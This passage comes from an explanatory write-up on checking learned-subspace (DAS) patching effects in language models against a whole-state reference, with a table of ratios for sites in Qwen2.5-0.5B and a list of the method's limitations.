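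1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, using the stricter reference inside the network. At a complete site, it equals the total effect and needs no separate measurement.
2. Divide the learned effect by it and give a confidence interval. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
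3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with frozen attention. Applied to the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the check gives these results for cross-entropy DAS, with effects as multiples of the total effect:

| site | DAS | whole-state reference | ratio | share of the DAS effect through attention |
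|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

A ratio below one does not count against a direction, because the reference may include what the site contributes together with another word. Inside the network, the check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, plus the runs on training pairs used to select the second region. The check works for subspaces found by any method.

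The reference can miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more regions together, or through the earlier tokens of a region. The complete maps cover only small models and rank one, and none of the models had instruction training. The study is a preprint from November 2026, so other groups have had little time to test its results. A proof checker has verified the mathematics, but it cannot check how well the first-order approximation fits a real model.

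The check measures the size of an effect, but it doesn't show whether the direction belongs to the variable. Makelov and colleagues have evidence that the model uses their residual direction for name order, yet that direction has a ratio above one. In their copying network, the direction that works through an unused coordinate has a ratio of exactly one.
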